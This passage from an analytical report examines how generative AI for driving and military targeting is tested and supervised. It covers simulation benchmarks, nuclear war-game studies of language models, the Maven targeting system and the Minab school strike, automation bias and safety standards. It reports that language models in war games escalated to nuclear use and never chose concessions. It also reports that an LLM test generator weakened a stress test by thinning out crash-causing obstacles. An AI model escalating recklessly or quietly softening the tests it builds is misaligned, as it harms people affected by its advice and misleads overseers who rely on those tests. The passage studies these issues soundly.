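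Interactive simulation, or closed-loop testing, lets errors build up, but its results depend on the simulated physics, the behavior of other road users and the scoring rules. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, the usual closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. The thresholds in its comfort check come from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and earlier researchers had not asked whether the check still measures the same thing inside a simulator. A smooth ride alone does not show that a car is driving well, because a car that gets stuck and never moves also gives a smooth ride.

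### Turns that succeed only on replay

Suppose a planner has a chance ε of making an error at each decision, as long as the scene resembles its training data. Suppose also, as a worst case, that one error takes the car into scenes so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong. Over T decisions, the expected number of errors is about

εT on replay, and εT²/2 in interactive simulation

because replay puts the car back on the human's path after every decision. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive produces 0.2 errors on replay and roughly 20 in simulation. Real planners recover from many errors, so the actual gap should be smaller.

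*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark and simulator results for ordinary turns at junctions. It tested six published driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real drives. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used replay benchmark that judges a four-second plan. These four models' plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule, but the models passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the simulator turns under a more lenient one.

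| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. The researchers traced many failures to small errors in the direction the car was pointing. A car pointing 4 degrees off course drifts about a metre sideways over 15 metres unless it corrects its heading. When the researchers rotated the car 4 degrees towards the outside of the turn at the junction entry, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 turns that it had previously passed from every starting position. Correcting each plan for the car's heading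 error, typically less than 2 degrees, turned 36 of 71 failed turns into passes. Corrections of the same size in a random direction did so for three.

These are research models, so the results are not failure rates for any car on sale. The simulators may also have caused some of the failures. The recorded human drive shows that a car can physically make the turn, but the human never had to steer by the simulated images. Gao and colleagues report that flaws in the images do not account for the failures, but models passed 64 per cent of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36 per cent in the other two. WA-JEPA ranked first of the six models in HUGSIM and fifth in AlpaSim. A difference in how hard the turns were would not by itself explain that change in rank.

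Replay is still useful if it measures the right things. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published replay scores with results on Bench2Drive. The distance between a planner's path and the human's was almost useless as a predictor. The rank correlation across seven planners was −0.14, where −1 would be perfect (the paper prints −0.36, but its table gives −0.14). NAVSIM's score did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, where 1 would be perfect. It is

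NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC measures avoiding collisions, DAC staying on the road, TTC keeping a safe time gap, C comfort and EP progress along the route. A collision or a departure from the road can therefore wipe out the whole score.

But the planner with the best collision score, SafeDrive, came only fifth of eight in simulation. Its caution lowered its NAVSIM score only slightly, whereas Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly. *DriveE2E* (2025) also found replay somewhat useful when the recorded scenes are difficult and varied, since the planner with the largest path error also drove worst in simulation. Replay can help developers discard bad planners early, but the LaWanle results show that a high score is not evidence that a car can get round a corner.

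### Generative models that build the tests

Developers now use generative models to create simulated worlds as well as to drive in them. Waymo (2026) has a "World Model" that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it, or change what the car did in a recorded drive and see what would have followed. Older simulators reconstruct scenes from recordings, which become less realistic when the car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo says its model stays realistic in those cases, but its announcement provides videos and no measurements to support this. The company also says that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations.

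Language models can write scenarios for simulated tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes using one on a laptop to design obstacle courses for a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order. A second language model criticised each design, a game engine ran it, and the results guided the next designs. The researchers compared 512 of these courses with two sets of 512 random ones, running each course 50 times. The robot failed more often on the language model's courses, although random placement also produced one extremely hard course.

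One revision shows that this method can weaken a stress test by removing hazards that cause crashes. On a course with obstacles crowded around the start, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs. The language model then thinned out those obstacles, "improving reliability and reducing crash count", and collisions fell to 89. However, the robot ran out of time more often on the revised course.

Diffusion models can search for failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second car arrives from one of the four roads. The self-driving car receives slightly wrong readings of the other car's position and speed. The diffusion model generates sequences of 23 sensor errors, one for each decision, that might cause a crash.

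Training starts with random sequences. The researchers simulate each one, record how close the cars come, and train the model on the tenth in which they come closest. The model then generates new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the distances stop shrinking. The method needs no crash data from real roads and no knowledge of how the driving software works. Training took 16 to 90 hours on one ordinary graphics card.

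To check the results, the researchers ran hundreds of millions of random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks. Some of these ended in crashes, and coverage in the table measures how much of the variety among those crashes the diffusion model reproduced, with 1 as the maximum.

| Second car comes from | Crashes per million random simulations | Crashes per million with the diffusion model | Coverage |
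|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 213,400 | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 9,400 | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 16,000 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 4,800 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model helped most where crashes were rarest. In the south scenario, 707 million random simulations produced 1,028 crashes, and the diffusion model could generate that many in about 5,000 attempts. An older search method found none there. But in the west scenario the diffusion model missed more than half of the variety in crashes, and the researchers could tell only because they had the random simulations to compare it with. Running enough random simulations for that comparison may take too much computation for a real car in a detailed simulator.

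A search like this finds ways to crash without showing how often they would happen. To estimate a rate, testers have to weight each crash:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) Σ c_i × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here N is the number of simulations, c_i is 1 if simulation i ends in a crash and 0 if not, p(x_i) is the probability of its conditions in real driving, and q(x_i) is the probability that the search generates them. The researchers in the intersection study knew p because they chose it, setting the sensor errors high enough to produce a reasonable number of crashes, but nobody knows p for rare events on real roads.

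### Rare events that the simulator also lacks

A simulator trained on a company's driving logs has the same gaps as a planner trained on those logs. If no log contains a fire engine reversing out of a side street, the planner has not been trained on that situation, and the simulator is unlikely to produce it and reveal the gap. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists weak performance on underrepresented data among the common limitations.

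Let u be the share of real miles that contain something the simulator cannot produce. If the car's failure rate is g on those miles and f on all others, then

real failure rate = (1 − u)f + ug

Billions of simulated miles can measure very precisely how often a car fails in situations the simulator includes, but not how often other situations occur on real roads or how often the car fails in them. Suppose one real mile in a million contains a situation the simulator lacks, and the car fails in a tenth of those miles. It then fails once every 10 million miles, even if it never fails in the simulator. Human drivers have injury crashes much more often than that, but if each failure killed someone, the death rate would be about ten times that of American roads.

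Engineers can estimate u from real driving with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised for codebreaking. If n₁ kinds of event have each occurred exactly once in N miles, the chance that the next mile brings a new kind is about n₁/N. With 40 such events in 200 million miles, that chance is about one in five million. The estimate depends on how engineers sort events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how the car will handle the new ones.

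Waymo's reply to the circularity problem is that its World Model is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can draw on events that no Waymo car has recorded. This is a good answer for how a tornado looks, but a weaker one for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data and the model has to extrapolate from data collected by Waymo's own sensors.

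Even a realistic simulation of a rare event may not be enough to show that a car handles it safely. Waymo showed its simulated flood in February 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It is unclear from the report whether Waymo had simulated such a road. Such a test would have been useful only if engineers had decided beforehand that slowing down without stopping was a failure.

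### Checking a simulator against reality

Song and colleagues note that European rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use. Engineers can run the same perception software on real and simulated images of one street and compare what it detects, since a simulated image that looks right to a person can still cause detection errors. They can also repeat a track test in the simulator and compare the car's movements. Predicting the results of new track tests is a harder check, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces results they already know.

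Overall agreement can hide a serious weakness. Suppose engineers run 200 scenarios both on a track and in a simulator:

| | Car passes on the track | Car fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes in the simulator | 170 | 10 |
| Car fails in the simulator | 8 | 12 |

The simulator's result matches the track result in 182 of 200 cases, or 91 per cent, but it misses 10 of the 22 real failures, which it is meant to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one real failure in 100, engineers would need about 300 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce them all. A good car rarely fails, so developers may have to include failures from older or deliberately weakened software. Even then, the evidence applies only to the kinds of conditions they compared, so a simulator that matches the track on dry roads may still wrongly predict how the car behaves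 on ice.

### Language models in simulated wars

Military staff work has no equivalent of a test track, so researchers run war games. Two studies from 2024 tested language models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, with no reliable pattern, according to Jensen and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models more aggressive.

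Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, forecast each other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

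| Highest level reached, as a share of a model's 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through simulated accidents after it had already chosen extreme actions. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who left out deadlines would have considered it restrained. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

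Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the team expanded to 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of these prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

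Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, which looks hard to reconcile with Payne's results. The number of turns explains some of the difference. At 2 per cent a turn, a model would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, the average length in Payne's study. But even GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, reached the tactical level or above in 64 per cent of its appearances. Some of those levels are threats rather than use, and Payne's game always ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play to win. The gap also resembles the one between replay and simulation in driving, because a model in a game has to deal with the consequences of its earlier moves.

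The experiments show that these models can recommend nuclear escalation, and that the recommendation can change with the country, the deadline or from one run to the next. They don't measure how often a real staff would receive or follow such advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that AI does not have the role these studies give it, and that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war. US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues agree that models should not make such decisions but expect them to influence the analysis that leaders read. Their benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. They add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently. A better test would give the same exercise to several real staffs, some with the model and some without,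 and compare their plans.

### Simulated miles and real ones

Cummings writes that simulation alone cannot make any data-driven AI system mature enough to deploy successfully. She cites as evidence the San Francisco crashes that developers had not expected. The flooded road case and the school bus fault, which persisted after Waymo's software fix, also support her claim.

Waymo's record does not refute her. Its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, but by February 2026 it had also driven nearly 200 million real miles without a human driver, and the company has used both to improve it. Waymo goes too far, though, when it says simulation ensures its cars can handle rare challenges "long before" encountering them on the road.

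Simulation can nevertheless teach a planner a lot. Gao and colleagues took a model designed only to keep a car in its lane and retrained 5 per cent of its parameters, first on driving logs and then in AlpaSim. In the second stage, the model drove by itself and learned the right response to situations that its own errors had caused. Its share of successful turns in AlpaSim rose from 19 to 51 per cent after the first stage and to 76 per cent after the second. The skill carried over to two simulators where the model had never trained, with the share rising over both stages from 11 to 56 per cent in Odyssey and from 3 to 47 per cent in HUGSIM, but nobody tested it on a road. Leaving the situations caused by the model's own errors out of the training lowered the results by 9 to 15 points.

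Cummings's "no" is probably right for cars and weapons in open surroundings, but it is too absolute, since crashes in a few fleets cannot rule out success for every possible system. Simulation is good at showing whether a fix works for a known problem and at finding new combinations of familiar hazards, but developers need real-world operation to learn what the simulator leaves out. A robotaxi company gets that experience every day, while an armed force at peace gets very little. The armed force is therefore likely to rely most on simulation where it has the least evidence that the simulator is accurate.

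### What a military test range would add

Cummings therefore wants governments to invest in physical ranges for testing military AI, with public and private partners sharing the cost and the data. On a range, a weapon's cameras and radar would have to work through real smoke, dust and vibration, and testers could jam its radio and satellite signals. The testers would know what was in every vehicle and building, and could repeat the same scenes after each model update. They could also run each test in a simulator first to predict the result, then count how many real failures the simulator missed.

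The range would be most useful for weapons that recognise and approach physical objects. To test a language model that ranks targets, testers would have to fabricate months of intelligence, including reports, intercepted calls and contradictory sources.

War would still differ from the range in ways that affect error rates. Soldiers who play the enemy follow safety rules and know that nobody will kill them, while a real enemy watches how a weapon behaves and changes its disguises within days. Frightened civilians flee at night without lights, carry belongings that look like weapons, or shelter in buildings that fighters have just left. Actors can imitate this, but nobody can say how closely. A desert range also has little in common with a city of collapsed buildings. Armed forces could correct some of these differences with data from operations, but as Cummings notes, they are reluctant to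 share the problems they find. One country's tests may therefore keep missing a failure that another country has already seen in combat.

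## Whether human supervision makes up for an unreliable model

Armed forces and car makers defend most present uses of generative models by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that person reliably stops the model's mistakes, gaps in testing matter much less. But supervisors can do this only if they have enough time to check the output and information that did not come from the model or its sources. They must also be able to notice an error, which is hard when it looks like the correct outputs before it, and have the authority to refuse even when that causes delay.

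All four conditions must hold for the supervisor to stop an error. If each holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones hold, the supervisor stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the errors. If the model errs once in 100 outputs, about one output in 300 would then contain an error that the supervisor doesn't stop.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of a language model being used in a targeting system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system, which the data company Palantir builds. By 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery for possible targets and mark each with a yellow box. A user checks the label, selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel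 and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen.

Claude's part is less clear. According to CSIS, language models let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help develop courses of action. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post went further, according to The Decoder, reporting that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

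The evidence therefore does not fully support the common claim, repeated by Kane and Chaudhry, that Claude generated the 1,000 or so targets of the first 24 hours. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day with help from Maven as a whole. Many were probably fixed sites that people had listed long before.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", according to RTÉ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for fixed sites. Analysts add a site to a list, military lawyers check the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed, so outsiders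 do not know how many of its recommendations the reviewers rejected.

### How long each target gets

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven for a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds. That figure probably describes capacity. CSIS calls 1,000 a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, and an official quoted in the book credited language models with a further fivefold increase in speed, which would raise 1,000 to 5,000. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day over its first 38 days, or one every four minutes.

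Critics often treat such intervals as the time a person had to think, but many people can review different targets simultaneously. If R reviewers each work h hours and share N targets equally, then

review time per target = R × h / N

The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, but CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. The table shows what staffs of those sizes could do if everyone spent a full 12-hour shift on review.

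| Targets per day | Average interval | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 4.8 hours |

Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is still in a field, but it is very little time to establish who uses a building. Scarce specialists have even less time: if four lawyers had to see all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have under three minutes for each. However, these figures exclude review done before the war. The danger is that an armed force will cut staff, as Maven allows, and also raise the number of targets, since both changes reduce the time to review each one.

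### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, Just Security reports. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the note, partly because their computer systems did not exchange data. Three people told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated alerts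 to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have been caused by new technology and was probably a common human one. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg in October that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

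These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a record, software passed the site on as a target, and other people trusted the software. A language model that never hallucinated would have repeated the mistake if it relied on the same record. Human review can suffer from common-cause failure too, because a reviewer who checks a recommendation against the database behind it will usually agree with it. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school.

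Rona (2026) reports in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the UN mission concluded in September that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. In April, Central Command received the findings of the Pentagon's own inquiry, Egypt Independent reported. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by 23 October the Pentagon had not published them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether Claude handled any document about the school.

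The reviewers in this case had more than 86 seconds. The site had been on file for years, and the normal process included a final check a day or two before the attack. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for information outside the database, or had acted on the alerts.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half the students had an automated aid that was usually right. They responded to 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the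 gauges in front of them were always correct.

Professional training helps, but not enough. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI and was sometimes deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
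| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. A targeting officer usually has less information than a radiologist, who can see the whole image.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the military task of identifying aircraft. After a first answer, participants could receive advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. How often people switched also depended on the difficulty of the task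 and how the researchers described the adviser's competence.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is not a basis for predicting how often a trained officer would defer to the AI. But the results suggest that a short introductory course could make matters worse by turning staff's distrust into overconfidence. This matters for a department that gave more than a million people access to chatbots within a year.

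### Battle plans in ten seconds

The US Air Force has compared planning software with human staff in a series of trials called DASH. In one 2025 trial, the software produced 10 courses of action in about 10 seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that not all of the software's options were completely viable, and that a person would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future.

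Later results were much better. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those from staff working without software, who took about 19 minutes. This is serious evidence against critics' assumption that human planning is safer. However, the 97 per cent figure is only for the best of several tools, tested on problems the Air Force had set, and the tools may not all have used generative models.

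The speed also shifts work from writing plans to checking them. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. In another DASH trial, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. If 3 per cent of 6,000 were unusable, there would be 180 bad plans, and nobody could read them all to find the bad ones. Officers would have to let software rank the plans and check only the top few, so their supervision would depend on the ranking.

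### Drivers who watch the road

The driver of a partly automated car has a simpler task, because the hazards are visible through the windscreen, but drivers still miss them. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. In most of the crashes investigators analysed, the driver braked or steered too late or not at all.

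Most of these drivers were probably not watching, and car makers have responded with cameras and reminders. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who together drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. Drivers ignored a reminder long enough to trigger a stronger one 64 per cent less often in the last week than in the first. They had learned to touch the wheel in time, whether or not they paid more attention to the road.

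Even a driver who is watching the road may fail to intervene. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many of these drivers had expected the car to avoid the object.

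Better software can make this problem worse. Someone who drives for an hour a day with a system that makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours will encounter one about every 2.7 years. By then they will have seen it handle thousands of similar scenes correctly and had almost no practice at taking over. Newer systems can also fail suddenly. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations by the company's Full Self-Driving software, such as running red lights. NHTSA asked, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

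Professional supervisors also get distracted. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company was paying the woman behind the wheel to watch the road. Federal investigators found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

### Help from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, but as Cummings notes, every self-driving service still relies on remote human supervision. A Waymo car sends remote workers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, along with its camera images. The workers can answer or suggest a path, but they do not steer, and the car's software decides whether to follow their suggestions. Cruise's chief executive said in November 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

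Remote help suits a car that has stopped because its software cannot determine how to continue. It cannot prevent most crashes, since a car at 12 metres per second travels 60 metres in the five seconds a worker might need to understand the scene. Remote help also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. A planner that misreads a street with high confidence sends no request, so remote workers never see the errors that are hardest for software to detect. When the car does send a request, the worker can be wrong, as with the Austin school bus.

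The number of workers matters for self-driving cars, as it does for targets. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or fewer than three per car. That is enough on an ordinary day. But when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across the city, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at the dark junctions at the same time. Requests accumulated, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. An event that makes one car need help tends to affect all of them, so supervisors have the least time for each request when demand is highest.

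### Where people catch errors

Supervision nevertheless stops many mistakes. Before Waymo removed its drivers in Phoenix, trained operators sat behind the wheel for 6.1 million miles. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) counted 18 actual collisions from this period and the first driverless trips, and 29 more in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. Most of the 47 were minor. If those simulations are accurate, the operators prevented more than half of the collisions. They could see the road and reach the brake, and their employer wanted them to use it.

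People can also correct a machine that is worse than they are at a visible task. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old and concern image recognition, which Claude does not perform in Maven, but they still illustrate how much accuracy depends on the reviewer's habits. An analyst who examines every image afresh should be right about 84 per cent of the time, while one who examines half and accepts the software's label for the rest would be right about 72 per cent.

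Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, recalls the most famous success of human supervision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack and correctly treated it as a false alarm. He knew the system was new and untested, and he had a single alarm to consider and time to doubt it. Getto asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, and argues that anyone who approves a thousand recommendations a day is rubber-stamping them. One person could not properly review that many in a day, but a large staff might.

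Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, shares this worry and wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough for an operator watching a drone's camera to see that it is diving towards an ambulance, but it would not be enough to discover that a building listed as a barracks has become a school.

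## What present standards require and where generative models do not fit them

The five-second pause that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would be an unusually precise rule. Most present standards for cars and weapons govern how engineers work and what they document, and few set a failure rate for the finished system. Some have the force of law, while others bind a company only if a customer writes them into a contract.

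### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the basic safety standard for car electronics. It dates from 2011, with a second edition in 2018, and covers hazards that arise when something malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programmer's mistake. Engineers rate each hazard for severity S (1 to 3), exposure E (1 to 4) and controllability C (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). The standard converts the ratings into a safety level with a table, which gives the same result as adding them up:

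S + E + C

A total of 10 means level D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a planner might accelerate the car towards a pedestrian on a city street. The injury could be fatal (severity 3), city driving is common (exposure 4), and nobody is at the wheel to intervene (controllability 3), so the hazard is at level D. The maker can lower controllability to 2 if a driver supervises and at least 90 per cent of drivers would avoid the harm. In the track test by Victor and colleagues, 28 per cent of drivers crashed while looking at the object ahead, so a score of 2 would have been too low for that hazard.

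At level D, the hardware should have less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such rate for software and instead requires traceable code and tests showing that each condition in each branch affects the result as intended. Neither requirement works for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its parameters and not on the program that runs them. A single street scene can exercise almost every line of that program, but this shows little about how the network will handle other scenes.

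A planner can also choose a fatal path when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Some come from a limit of the system, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, and others from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger each hazard, then improve the design or restrict how the system is used. They also search for unknown hazards until the remaining risk meets a criterion that the maker has chosen and justified.

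This standard suits generative models better, but it works only if engineers can describe the triggers. Waymo could keep its cars away from fast roads where flooding was likely because it knew flooding was the problem. When errors follow no pattern that engineers can describe, a maker has only the statistical argument, which can require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Retraining can also create new triggers, much as Waymo's August 2025 release created the school bus fault.

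Neither standard is law in itself. Car makers commonly require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and a court may treat either standard as evidence of good practice.

### Standards written for learned software

Defenders of the present system reply that newer standards were written with learned components in mind. Two good examples are UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, both voluntary.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The developer must write a safety case, and the standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, including problems specific to machine learning. An independent assessor checks the case. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For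 example, if the case assumes that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters, the developer must count the violations and review the case if they exceed that rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the whole car, specify what the training and test data must contain, look for gaps in the data, and keep monitoring the component after release. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must convert into a more permanent one or withdraw within six years.

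As the reply says, these documents do not require anyone to read a network line by line. But they allow for learned software by requiring the developer to argue that it is safe, and the developer still has to find the evidence. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a generative planner can satisfy it if an assessor finds the safety case convincing. ISO/PAS 8800's data requirements are harder to meet. A car maker that adapts a vision-language model can document its own recorded drives, but it may know little about the internet text and images on which another company first trained the model.

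The reply is strongest for a network that detects pedestrians, because engineers can specify what it should detect, label test images and count the misses. It is weaker for a planner, because nobody has a complete set of correct answers to check its paths against.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted on 24 June 2026 for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. Under the treaty that governs the main regulation, the vote was only a step towards adoption, although several announcements, including Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), described the rules as adopted.

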